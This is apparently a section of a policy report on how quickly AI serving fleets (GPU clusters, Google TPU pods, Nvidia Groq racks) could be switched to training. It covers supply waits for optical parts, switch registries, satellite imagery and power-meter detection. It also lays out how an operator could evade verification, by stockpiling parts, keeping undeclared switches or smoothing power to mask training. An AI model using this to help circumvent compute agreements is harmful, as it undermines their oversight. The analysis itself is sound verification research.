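The estimate of six to twelve weeks for converting a 100,000-GPU serving fleet assumes that all the parts are on site. An operator who ordered them in 2026 would probably wait a year or more, largely because the lasers used in optical transceivers are in short supply. The exceptions are operators who already own the parts or have large contracts for them, most likely the biggest AI companies.

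### How long buyers wait

There seems to be no public record of delivery times for a whole training network, but a few suppliers and buyers have given figures. Arista, an American company that builds data center switches around other companies' chips, told investors in spring 2026 that waits of 52 weeks were becoming common for key components, according to Converge Digest's *Arista Networks Reports 35% Q1 Revenue Growth*. Arista expected shortages to last one to two years and had committed to $8.9 billion of purchases, mostly of chips. The 52 weeks are Arista's own wait for components, and its customers may wait less if it has stock or longer if it still has to build the switch.

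EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) reports that the typical equipment wait at RETN, which operates a long-distance fiber network, grew from about three months to between 12 and 15. Some orders took 18 months or longer. Data center operators buy different equipment, so RETN's experience is only a rough guide to their waits. No one seems to have published wait times for network cards, which come mainly from Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD.

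The longest queue is for lasers. In March 2026, the chief executive of Lumentum, a leading American laser maker, said the company had sold out until the end of 2027 (Phillips, 2026, *Lumentum CEO*). By October it had sold out to 2029, according to Holloway (2026) in *Lumentum Shares Jump as CEO Says Orders Sold Out to 2029*. A Chinese account of the October interview, 张's *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年*, adds that new production capacity takes three to five years to build.

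Laser makers have an interest in telling investors that demand is high, but their customers are backing the claim with money. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026) reports that one new contract came with more than $5 billion in purchase commitments. Nvidia has also invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and its rival Coherent, according to James (2026) in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*.

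Even so, a new buyer of transceivers would not necessarily have to wait until 2029, because transceiver makers have already reserved many of those lasers. The makers decide which customers get transceivers first, and small buyers are likely to come last. When demand exceeded Lumentum's capacity by about 30% in 2025, the company rationed its lasers to key customers, according to TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026).

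### The laser inside the transceiver

A transceiver sends data by producing light and varying it to carry a signal. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) does both on one chip of indium phosphide, a crystal that emits light at wavelengths that travel best through glass fiber. Yole Group's *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints* calls the laser the most visible constraint and says the shortage is worst for EMLs. According to TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025), Nvidia had secured so much EML capacity by December 2025 that lead times extended beyond 2027.

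Transceiver makers can avoid EMLs by using silicon photonics, in which a silicon chip varies the light and the laser only has to shine steadily. Most transceivers of 800 Gb/s and above are already moving to this design, according to *SiPh shifts optical module bottleneck upstream* (Hsu, 2026). But these simpler continuous-wave lasers, like EMLs, are made on indium phosphide wafers, so the shortage moves to the wafers. Indium phosphide was still in short supply in late November 2026, according to *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026).

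A few companies dominate each stage. The EML share in the table comes from I-Connect007, the continuous-wave share from Semiconductor Today, and the transceiver share from the research firm Counterpoint, as reported in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Part | Main makers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | Innolight and Eoptolink (China), Coherent and Lumentum (US) | Chinese companies supply two thirds of the world total |
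| EMLs | Lumentum, Broadcom, Mitsubishi Electric | These three hold about 72% |
| Continuous-wave lasers | Broadcom, Sumitomo Electric, Coherent, LandMark/LuxNet | These hold about 74% of capacity |

### Delivery time against installation time

The next table combines these waits with the earlier estimate for installation and testing. The wait in the top row is based on the figures from Arista and RETN, and the other two are guesses.

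| Source of the parts | Wait for parts | Installation and testing | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New order, no existing contract | 12 to 18 months | 6 to 12 weeks | 13 to 21 months |
| Deliveries diverted from a large contract | 1 to 3 months | 6 to 12 weeks | 2 to 6 months |
| Storage, or a cluster that has closed | Up to 2 weeks | 6 to 12 weeks | 6 to 14 weeks |

An operator can shorten the wait by ordering fewer transceivers. The full design for 100,000 H100s takes about 350,000. With copper cables inside the racks and 7:1 oversubscription at the top of the network, only the links between switches need optics. Those links have about 228,000 ends, and each transceiver serves two ends, so about 114,000 transceivers are enough.

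A smaller cluster needs far fewer switches and transceivers. Two tiers of 128-port switches, 192 in all, can connect 8,192 GPUs. The network needs about 8,200 transceivers if the links inside the racks are copper, or about 20,500 if they are optical. At the 400 trillion operations a second per GPU assumed earlier, such a cluster could match GPT-4's training computation in about 76 days. TrendForce forecast that manufacturers would ship nearly 63 million transceivers of 800 Gb/s or more in 2026. At that rate, the world produces 8,200 in about an hour, and a buyer might find that many at a distributor or on the used market. The shortage is therefore a much bigger obstacle to converting 100,000 GPUs than to converting 8,000.

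The long wait may also disappear just when negotiators are relying on it. Buyers wait so long in 2026 because AI companies are building clusters at record speed. If governments stopped large training runs, many of those orders would be canceled, and waits could fall back toward the three months that RETN used to see. That might take a year or two, because serving fleets would still need some optics and laser makers would have old orders to fill. But negotiators should not count on a 52-week wait in an agreement meant to last decades.

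### Operators who already have the parts

A large AI company can avoid the queue in several ways. One is to divert part of a standing order, as in the table's middle row. According to 华尔街见闻's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, Google ordered 12 million optical modules in April 2026 for future clusters of its own AI chips, and split the whole order between Innolight and Eoptolink. Those modules sit next to the chip and would not fit an ordinary switch, but they show how large such orders can be, since 350,000 transceivers would be 3% of that number.

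An operator could also stockpile parts, and in 2026 it would have a good excuse. In August, news broke that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceivers. The headline of Schuman (2026), *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, suggested that it might be time to stock up. The FCC's September equipment rule named none of the leading Chinese transceiver makers, and by November the agency had still not issued a ban. It was considering one that covered only 3.2 Tb/s models, according to 凤凰网's *微软等科技企业反对限制中国光收发器* (2026). Those models will not be in wide use until about 2029, so such a ban would hardly affect a conversion with today's parts.

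An American industry group lobbying against the ban argued that cloud companies had bought AI chips early and might be unable to use them on schedule without transceivers to connect them. The group had reason to exaggerate, but its argument shows that companies do buy chips and optics separately. It would be equally normal for a company worried about shortages to stockpile transceivers, so a warehouse full of spares would be weak evidence of its owner's plans.

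The agreement could create the largest stockpiles. If operators had to remove the scale-out networks from existing clusters, each cluster like Colossus would leave behind a full set of switches and transceivers that had already worked together. An operator allowed to keep them in a locked room could convert the fleet in two or three months. One that had to sell or destroy them would have to order replacements and wait behind other buyers. The rules for removed parts could therefore affect conversion time more than how the operator disconnects the network. Destroying the parts would be expensive, though, and might discourage governments from signing.

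### Switches with built-in optics

Switches with built-in optics don't need separate transceivers at the switch end. Nvidia has started delivering an InfiniBand switch of this kind, and Lambda received some of the first, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA's First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda*. Each switch has 144 ports at 800 Gb/s. Its lasers are in 18 removable modules, each supplying eight ports.

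Lambda says that a data center with 128,000 GPUs would otherwise use 655,000 transceivers in its switches, which is close to the five switch ports per GPU of a full three-tier network. By the same formula, the new design would need about 4,400 switches with 80,000 laser modules. An operator would have far fewer parts to buy and test, but would still need indium phosphide lasers, as well as separate transceivers for the servers' network cards. In 2026, built-in optics are therefore more useful for cutting power use and failures than for getting around the shortage, especially since Lambda's first units were engineering samples.

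### What purchases reveal

An order for a 100,000-GPU network would be too small a share of world sales for an analyst to notice from market totals alone. The network would use 350,000 transceivers, and the 250,000 on the switch side would be 800 Gb/s models, equal to 0.4% of the shipments TrendForce forecast for 2026.

The operator's own accounts would be more useful. In a cluster like Colossus, each server has eight 400 Gb/s ports for the scale-out network and one for the front end. If both networks used the same design, the scale-out network would need eight times as many switch ports. An auditor who compared a company's GPU count with its purchases of switches and transceivers could therefore ask why it needed so many if it only served models.

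This works best for a company that does little else. A general cloud company also connects ordinary servers and storage, replaces old equipment and builds new sites. Microsoft alone is building 35 data centers in the US and plans 134 more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. Microsoft could plausibly assign one network's worth of parts to any of these sites and move the parts later. InfiniBand switches are more suspicious than Ethernet ones, because few ordinary cloud services need them, but Colossus shows that an operator can train on Ethernet.

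Customs records add little. Their categories are too broad to distinguish transceivers for training networks from other transceivers, and they omit parts that a company buys from a domestic factory or moves between its own sites. The American measures on transceivers in 2026 also concern imports and espionage, and were not designed to reveal who is building a training cluster. They do require more detailed records. The FCC's new framework covers a product's chips, firmware, design ownership and place of production, according to *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips* (Li, 2026). Inspectors would need to know where a part went, but these records only trace its origin.

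### Tracking network equipment like chips

Scher and Thiergart propose that governments track AI chips through the supply chain and then monitor them in known data centers. They prefer this to searching for secret data centers, partly because chips are close to the activity an agreement would regulate and pass through a narrow supply chain. No one seems to have published a comparable proposal for network equipment, but their reasons help show how well tracking it might work.

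Transceivers would be hard to track. Manufacturers ship tens of millions a year for many purposes, and a single module may pass through several companies. *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, a guide from the parts distributor Fusion Worldwide, reports that Nvidia does not make its own optics and that Innolight and Eoptolink together provide about 60% of its 800 Gb/s supply. The lasers come from fewer factories, but counting them at the factory would not show which data centers have the finished modules.

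Large switches are a better target for a registry than transceivers. The 100,000-GPU network has about 90 transceivers for every switch, so a registry of switches would be far smaller. Few companies make the chips for the largest switches. The makers could report each sale, and operators could report each move, as they would for AI chips. Built-in optics would help, because one serial number would then cover the switch and most of its optical parts.

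Such a registry would impose paperwork on many businesses unrelated to AI, since ordinary clouds use large switches too. It would also miss switches that operators already own unless they declared them honestly at the start, and 192 undeclared switches would be enough to connect 8,192 GPUs. The registry would therefore be most useful as a supplement to chip tracking, because inspectors who already knew where the GPUs were could look for switches arriving at the same sites.

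## Google's TPU pods and Nvidia's Groq racks

A registry of switches would help only where an operator has to bring switches in. Google's AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), come in pods with optical switches that can join thousands of chips within seconds. By contrast, the chips in Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, announced in 2026 for serving, have very fast links to one another but so little memory that an operator who wanted to train a large model would probably replace them.

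### How mirrors connect the racks

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the first supercomputer in production use with optical circuit switches, which Google has run since 2020. Each rack holds 64 chips, connected by copper cables in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 outward links, and these 96 links leave the rack as optical fibers.

The fibers lead to optical circuit switches, in which tiny movable mirrors reflect the beam from one fiber into another. The two fibers then work like a single long cable until the mirrors move. An ordinary network switch has to turn the light into an electrical signal, read the address on each packet of data, and turn the signal back into light, whereas an optical circuit switch redirects the light without reading the data.

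Each switch serves two matching links on opposite faces of every rack, so 96 fibers per rack need 48 switches. A switch has 128 working ports, two for each of the 64 racks in a full machine of 4,096 chips. The operator can tilt the mirrors to make any two racks neighbors in the network, wherever they stand in the building, so the racks can form a long row or a large block. The last rack in each direction connects back to the first, so the network is a 3D torus, in which every row is a ring.

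The mirrors move in milliseconds. Google puts the time to set up a new torus at about ten seconds.

### Why Google uses them

Failures were one of the main reasons Google connected the racks with optical switches. Every four chips depend on a host, an ordinary server that feeds them data, and a full machine has 1,024 hosts. Suppose each host works 99% of the time. A job on 1,024 chips needs 256 hosts. Without optical switches, it would need a fixed set of hosts, and the chance that all 256 are working is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%. With optical switches, the job can use any 16 racks that are fully working. All 16 hosts in a rack are working at once about 85% of the time, so about 54 of the 64 racks are usable on average, enough for three such jobs at once. This matches Jouppi and colleagues' finding that jobs of this size can use three quarters of the machine.

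*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports that this kind of reconfiguration keeps Google's TPU v4 machines available 99.98% of the time, and that about 1% of training jobs experience a hardware outage.

Google also uses the switches for other purposes:

- A 256-chip job can take any four free racks. On the previous generation, the scheduler had to find 256 idle chips next to one another.
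- Customers can share a machine with no network path between their racks.
- A new rack can start work as soon as its own 64 chips and cables pass their tests. The previous generation was unusable until all 1,024 chips were ready.
- Users can choose a shape that suits their model. In the examples that Jouppi and colleagues give, changing the shape and the training settings together raised performance by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3.

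The optical equipment accounts for less than 5% of the machine's cost and less than 3% of its power. Google routinely regroups its racks. On one day in November 2022, 29% of the groups in use had fewer than 64 chips and about 8% had 2,048 or more.

### Mirrors as an interconnect limit

The same switches could enforce an interconnect limit. If the mirrors kept every rack separate, a TPU v4 machine would become 64 pods of 64 chips. Each pod would have about 2 TB of memory, a quarter of what DeepSeek's recipe needs to train DeepSeek-V3. As in a GPU cluster, the limit would also have to cover the data center network that connects the hosts.

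Inspectors would have fewer devices to guard than in a GPU fleet. At 48 switches per 4,096 chips, a fleet of 100,000 chips has about 1,200 switches, while the same number of GPUs in eight-GPU servers would need 12,500 limiters. But anyone who controls the switches could rejoin the racks in seconds. Unplugging the fibers would slow this down. A full machine has 6,144 fibers, and a crew of 20 could plug them all back in within about ten hours, at two minutes per fiber. For 100,000 chips, the same crew would need about ten days, slightly longer than the estimate for unplugged GPU cables.

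### The TPUs of 2026

Google now designs separate systems for training and serving. In April 2026 it announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for serving, and in November it added two more chips. The table combines figures from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) and *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* (Tom's Hardware).

| System | Main purpose | Topology | Memory per chip | Peak speed with 4-bit numbers (operations a second) |
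|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | Large-scale training | 3D torus, up to 9,600 chips | 216 GB | 12.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| TPU 8i | Serving and reasoning | Boardfly, up to 1,152 chips | 288 GB | 10.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| TPU 8tx | Confidential serving | Boardfly | Not stated | Not stated |
| TPU 8i Max | Serving with very long inputs | Not stated | Not stated | About 20.2 × 10¹⁵ |

Boardfly, the topology of 8i systems, has shorter paths than a torus. Each tray holds four chips in a ring. Copper cables connect every tray to the seven others in its group, which has 32 chips. Optical circuit switches then connect 36 groups into a pod, in which up to 1,024 chips are active. Any chip can reach any other in at most seven hops. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway around each ring, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away. The difference matters most for mixture-of-experts models, because any chip may have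 to send a token to any other. Much of the traffic in ordinary training goes between neighbors, which suits a torus.

TPUs built for serving can also train models. Vahdat writes in Google's launch announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, that both the 8t training chip and the 8i serving chip "can run various workloads" and support the same programming frameworks, including JAX and PyTorch. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* recommends the 8i for reinforcement learning as well as serving, and the 8tx for small-scale training. According to Tom's Hardware, the 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t but has Boardfly wiring and different host processors. An inspector who identified only the chip could not tell whether it belonged to a training system or a serving system.

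No one seems to have published a test of training a large model from scratch on 8i pods, but the specifications suggest that it would work. The 8i has 80% of the 8t's peak speed and a third more memory. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, a tenth of its 4-bit peak, a pod of 1,024 could do DeepSeek-V3's training computation in about 42 days and GPT-4's in about eight months. The pod would need no new links, because it already uses its internal network for serving. An interconnect limit that treated each 8i pod as a single unit would not prevent such training.

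Joining several pods depends on the network between them. Google introduced a scale-out network called Virgo for the 8t, which links more than 134,000 chips. Earlier TPUs used Google's general data center network to join pods, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The 8i may still use that network, which could be fast enough for training. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, each pod of 128 H100s sends 131 GB/s of gradients. An 8i pod would compute about 20 times as fast, so it could process 20 times as much text between exchanges and still send one gradient every six seconds. Spread over the pod's 1,024 chips, 131 GB/s is only about 1 Gb/s per chip.

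An operator might prefer a torus for such a run. ServeTheHome reports that the 8i supports several topologies, without naming the others. The mirrors can rearrange the links between groups but not the copper cables inside them, so changing to a torus might require moving those cables by hand. Each tray uses 11 links within its group, which makes 1,584 cables in a pod. At ten minutes per cable, 20 people could move them all in about 13 hours, assuming the cables are separate and within reach.

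### How long a TPU conversion takes

Converting a TPU pod mainly means changing its configuration. The operator lets the current requests finish, resets the mirrors and starts the training program. DeepSeek's longest answers take several minutes, the mirrors need about ten seconds, and ByteDance's training programs took 4.5 to 16 minutes to start. An operator with working training software could probably convert a healthy pod in under an hour, as DeepSeek can with its servers. Google has not published how often its pods change between serving and training, or how long the change takes.

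As on Colossus 1, a first run across many pods could take days to start. No one would have to deliver parts or move cables, so the clearest traces would be in the switches' configuration records.

These estimates apply most directly to older TPUs, because Google still listed all four new systems as "coming soon" in November 2026. The newest TPU that customers could use was Ironwood, which Google sells for both training and serving. An Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips and a peak speed of 42.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At a fifth of that speed, one pod could match GPT-4's training computation in about a month.

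Google is also no longer the only company that operates TPUs. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) says that customers can now install them in their own data centers. An agreement that relied on Google to control the mirrors would therefore have to cover those customers too.

### What is in a Groq rack

Groq 3 LPX uses language processing units (LPUs), chips based on technology from the startup Groq. Each rack has 256 LPUs, in 32 trays of eight. Nvidia designed the LPUs to write answers quickly. An LPU avoids most of the waiting for memory that a GPU does, because it keeps its data in SRAM, very fast memory on the chip itself. SRAM takes up a lot of space, so each LPU has only 500 MB of it, compared with 80 GB of ordinary GPU memory on an H100.

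LPX also depends on GPUs. Nvidia describes it as an extension of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt and store the KV cache. For each new token, they compute the parts of every layer that use the cache, while the LPUs compute the experts. The two kinds of chip pass intermediate results back and forth until the answer is complete.

The table shows which features of the rack would stand in the way of training a large model.

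| Feature | Groq 3 LPX rack | Obstacle to training? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | 128 GB of SRAM | Yes, the main one |
| Slower memory | About 12 TB of DDR5 | Large enough for some models, but would slow training down |
| Number formats | 8-bit and larger | No |
| Arithmetic | 315 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | No |
| Links | 2.5 TB/s per chip | Not within a rack |
| Software | Plans every operation in advance, for serving | Probably; the operator would need new software |

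The LPU's number formats do not seem to be a barrier to training, even though a serving chip can use less precise numbers than a training chip. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that the current LPU cannot use formats smaller than 8 bits, and that its 2027 successor will add a 4-bit one for serving. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for training V3 in 8-bit numbers.

The links are also good enough for training. Each LPU has 96 links of 112 Gb/s, for a total of 2.5 TB/s in both directions, compared with 1.8 TB/s for a GPU in a GB200 rack. The links can extend to other racks. An interconnect limit would therefore have to apply to LPX racks as it does to any others, even though their memory makes them poor training machines.

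### Whether a Groq rack could train

A Groq rack has 128 GB of SRAM, less than the memory of two H100s. At DeepSeek's 12 bytes per parameter, it could hold the weights, gradients and optimizer state for a model with about 10 billion parameters, with no room for intermediate results. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs, but holding the same data for that model in SRAM would take 8.1 TB, or 64 racks with over 16,000 LPUs.

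The slower memory makes training on fewer racks conceivable. Each tray can have up to 384 GB of it, which adds up to the 12 TB that Nvidia lists for a rack. That is enough to hold DeepSeek-V3's 8.1 TB of parameters, gradients and running averages, which the chips would have to bring into SRAM piece by piece, writing the updated values back. If a tray could move 300 GB/s, a guess based on ordinary server memory, reading and writing all 8.1 TB once would take just under two seconds. That would be tolerable for a training step of several seconds, but a step also has to read the parameters more than once and store intermediate results for every token in the batch, so the real slowdown could be much greater.

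The rack has plenty of computing power by comparison. At a fifth of peak speed, ten racks could do all of DeepSeek-V3's training computation in about 68 days. They would probably take much longer in practice, because the LPUs would often be waiting for data from the slower memory.

It is harder to judge whether the software could support training. An LPU's compiler schedules each calculation and transfer in advance, whereas a GPU's hardware sets much of the timing while a program runs. Scheduling in advance keeps delays short and predictable. Training consists largely of the same kind of matrix multiplication as serving, so a compiler could in principle schedule it too. Nvidia describes the LPUs only as inference hardware and recommends Rubin GPUs for training. There seems to be no published attempt to train a large model on LPX.

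Training a large model on LPX is untested and would almost certainly be inefficient, but nothing in the specifications rules it out. A determined developer might get it to work after months of programming, so it would be a poor choice for an operator in a hurry.

### Replacing the Groq racks

Training on GPUs is easier. An operator of LPX racks should already have GPUs, because LPX racks depend on them for part of the work. It could switch off the LPX racks and convert the GPU racks, which would take from an hour to many months depending on their network. The amount of computing power lost depends on the mix of racks at the site.

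To use the rest of the site for training, the operator would have to replace the LPUs. LPX shares a rack design with Nvidia's GPU racks, so new GPU racks might fit the existing power and cooling. Judging by the two Colossus sites, installing about 100,000 GPUs would take two to three months once the racks arrived. Even 20 GB200 racks could do GPT-4's training computation in about six weeks, at the speed Lucid Computing assumes for each rack. But under an agreement that tracked AI chips, even a delivery that small should show up in the records.

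An operator could also leave the LPX racks in place to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, while the GPUs did the training.

### How common specialized chips are

Most serving fleets in 2026 probably fall between these two designs, using general-purpose GPUs that can train once they have a suitable network. No one seems to have published a count of serving chips by type. Rack2Cloud's *The Training/Inference Split Is Now Hardware*, a blog post from an infrastructure consultancy, says that most enterprise teams still serve models on the GPU clusters they use for training, but gives no data.

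Product dates are better evidence. LPX entered full production only in 2026, and the 8i was not yet available in November, so neither can make up much of the installed total. DeepSeek's fleet and Colossus 1, the large serving fleets described earlier, both run on Nvidia GPUs. Older serving-only chips exist. Amazon sells its Trainium chips for training too, so ServeTheHome goes too far when it says that the other large cloud companies design their own chips only for inference.

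As companies buy more specialized hardware, their fleets will not necessarily become harder to convert. More LPX racks would leave a larger part of a site unsuited to training, while more TPU 8i pods would add chips that an operator can switch to training within an hour.

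## What satellites and power meters can show

An operator who switches a TPU pod or a fleet like DeepSeek's to training changes only software and settings, which no outside camera can record. Satellite images show how large a data center is and when it grows, so they could help only with conversions that need a lot of new equipment. A fast electricity meter is more promising, because a large training run makes a whole site's power use rise and fall in a rhythm that serving lacks. But the meter can detect training only after it starts, and equipment that companies install to protect the power grid can hide the rhythm.

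### Estimating a site's size from above

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, keeps a public database of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

Analysts recognize an AI data center by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent, and analysts use them to date land clearing and new roofs. Commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less show the individual fans on a cooling unit.

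The fans matter because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that estimates a unit's cooling capacity from its type, fans and footprint. Analysts multiply that capacity by the number of units, then subtract an allowance for other heat sources, such as lighting, to estimate the power available to the computers. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model estimates their capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers works out to about 212 MW.

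Most estimates are rougher. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but it had tuned the model partly on those same figures. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause larger errors, and initially led to an impossible estimate of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin. A standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling equipment outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

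Permits and company statements help narrow the range of possible power figures. For the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

None of this shows what the chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's computing power at about 199,000 H100s, but it lists the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". The estimates are also too rough to detect a new scale-out network. By the earlier figures, a network for 100,000 GPUs would add about 12 MW to the servers' 128 MW, an increase of 9%.

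### Gas turbines in Memphis

Thermal cameras can show which machines are running. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal group, arranged a flight over xAI's Colossus site, where xAI had applied for permits for 15 gas turbines. Ordinary photographs showed 35 turbines, according to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center*. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that thermal images showed 33 of them giving off heat.

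A photographer took the thermal images from an airplane with a handheld camera, not from a satellite, according to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*. Floodlight journalists later used a drone to film xAI's turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. Both methods need access to the airspace, which a government could refuse.

The Memphis images showed that the site was generating far more of its own power than the permit application suggested. They could not have shown a change from serving to training, because the turbines would look the same either way, and a converted serving fleet may not need new ones.

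### Which steps leave a trace outside

Images with 30 cm pixels show buildings, substations, cooling units and vehicles, but not the cables and switches under a roof. The table applies these limits to the six steps of converting a fleet that starts with no scale-out network. There seems to be no published test of whether analysts can recognize such a conversion from outside, so the table's entries are judgments.

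| Step | Possible trace outside | Why it may be missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the parts | Delivery trucks | Data centers receive equipment all the time |
| Install the switches | New cooling units or transformers | The site may have spare capacity |
| Run the links | Cars of the cabling crew; trenches between buildings | Other building work; existing cable ducts |
| Set the topology | None | |
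| Change the software | None | |
| Test and repair | None in images; swings on a power meter | Smoothing equipment |

New cooling equipment would be the clearest sign. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, puts the capacity of a typical air-cooled chiller at a few hundred tons of cooling. A 300-ton chiller removes about 1 MW of heat, so a network that draws 12 MW would need about a dozen. An analyst could count them by comparing images from before and after the conversion. But the operator could avoid buying any chillers by switching off some of the GPUs.

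Deliveries would be harder to interpret. If each truck carries 20 racks, the roughly 490 racks of switches would take about 25 truckloads, or two to four a week over six to twelve weeks. A satellite that passes once a day would miss many of these deliveries, and trucks carrying replacement servers would look the same.

A crew of 200 technicians might be easier to detect. A car is about 15 pixels long in a satellite image with 30 cm resolution, so an analyst could count the cars in the parking lot and compare the number with earlier months. An extra hundred cars would stand out at a quiet, finished site, but they would blend in with the builders' cars at a site that is still expanding, as many of the largest are.

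Conversions from other starting points would be even less visible. Reconnecting cables would bring only a small crew to the site for about a week, and removing a software limit would bring nobody. Satellite images are therefore useful for detecting the slowest kind of conversion, and even then mainly if the operator has to expand the site's power or cooling.

### Why training makes a site's load swing

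Electricity use is more closely tied to what the chips are doing. In each training step, the GPUs draw nearly their maximum power while they compute and may fall almost to idle while the network averages their gradients. The GPUs in a run work in sync, so their power swings add up instead of canceling out.

In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published power measurements from a large training job on H100 servers. Most of the power swings had frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or between one cycle every five seconds and three every second. The paper puts the swings at tens or hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI racks, reports that an H100's power falls by 80% almost instantly when the chips begin communicating. An H100 draws up to 700 W, so if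 100,000 of them did this together, the site's load would drop by up to 56 MW.

*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) points out that a site's substation and grid connection carry the same sudden power swings as the racks. Grid monitoring has already picked up such signals. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) cites disturbance reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz.

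Serving has no common rhythm of this kind, because separate copies of a model answer different users at different moments. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that serving does not cause patterns like those of training. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that the fluctuations should be smaller because serving may use smaller groups of synchronized servers.

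Serving load also follows a slower, daily cycle as users wake up and go to bed. An inspector could notice a conversion from the loss of this cycle only if it was visible beforehand, and it may not have been. DeepSeek's nightly switch would keep its load steadier, and a company with users in many time zones has a smaller drop at night. Koopmanschap and Barten report that data center load in general varies little over the day.

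Ordinary utility records would not show the fast swings either. Utilities typically compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. At one cycle per second, even a five-minute average covers 300 cycles, so an inspector would need a faster meter.

### Smoothing for the grid's sake

The companies that run these clusters want to eliminate these power swings, which can damage power plants. A turbine and its generator turn on a long shaft that can twist back and forth at certain frequencies, and repeated pushes at one of those frequencies may wear out or break the shaft. Long transmission lines also have natural frequencies, some below 1 Hz. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida drove oscillations in the grid with about 200 MW until operators took it out of service. Choukse and colleagues warn that the synchronized load of a large training job could be much greater.

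One of three remedies tested for swings in power use is Firefly, a program that gives the GPUs extra arithmetic whenever their activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5%. Another is a feature of Nvidia's GB200 that keeps each GPU's power above a chosen floor. In a simulation based on the measured training job, a floor of 90% of rated power raised total energy use by 10.5%. Short peaks can reach 110% of rated power, so the load could still vary by a fifth of the GPUs' rated power.

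The third remedy is to put batteries or other energy storage in the racks. The storage charges while the GPUs wait and discharges while they compute, so it wastes little energy. *EasyRider* describes a rack power supply that spreads a sudden change in power draw over 30 seconds or more.

Such equipment is already in use. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks that limit rises in power, store energy and deliberately give the GPUs extra work. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* presents a software version for machines the company already had. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that another program "completely mitigated" the pulses from training across a large cluster.

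Smoothing is therefore weak evidence that an operator is hiding something. But a site that only serves models needs it much less, so an agreement could require operators to turn it off at declared serving sites. Inspectors could check a software setting or a battery room fairly easily, but energy storage inside thousands of racks would be harder to check or disconnect.

### Detecting a training run at the site's meter

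In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could reveal a large training run. They used simulated data because they had no measurements from a real site. In the simulation, one main job, either training or serving, takes up 90% of the AI load, and some smaller training jobs run in the background.

Real training steps speed up and slow down as chips overheat or links get congested, so their frequency drifts, and a simple test for one strong frequency can miss it. The researchers therefore divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measure the strength of each frequency in every piece. A program then searches for the strongest sequence of frequencies that changes only gradually from piece to piece. Sonar operators use the same technique to follow a ship's engine noise.

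When the operator did not try to hide training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs and falsely flagged 1% of serving. The best simple test caught 98% of runs with a steady frequency but only 23% when the frequency drifted moderately. The program needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

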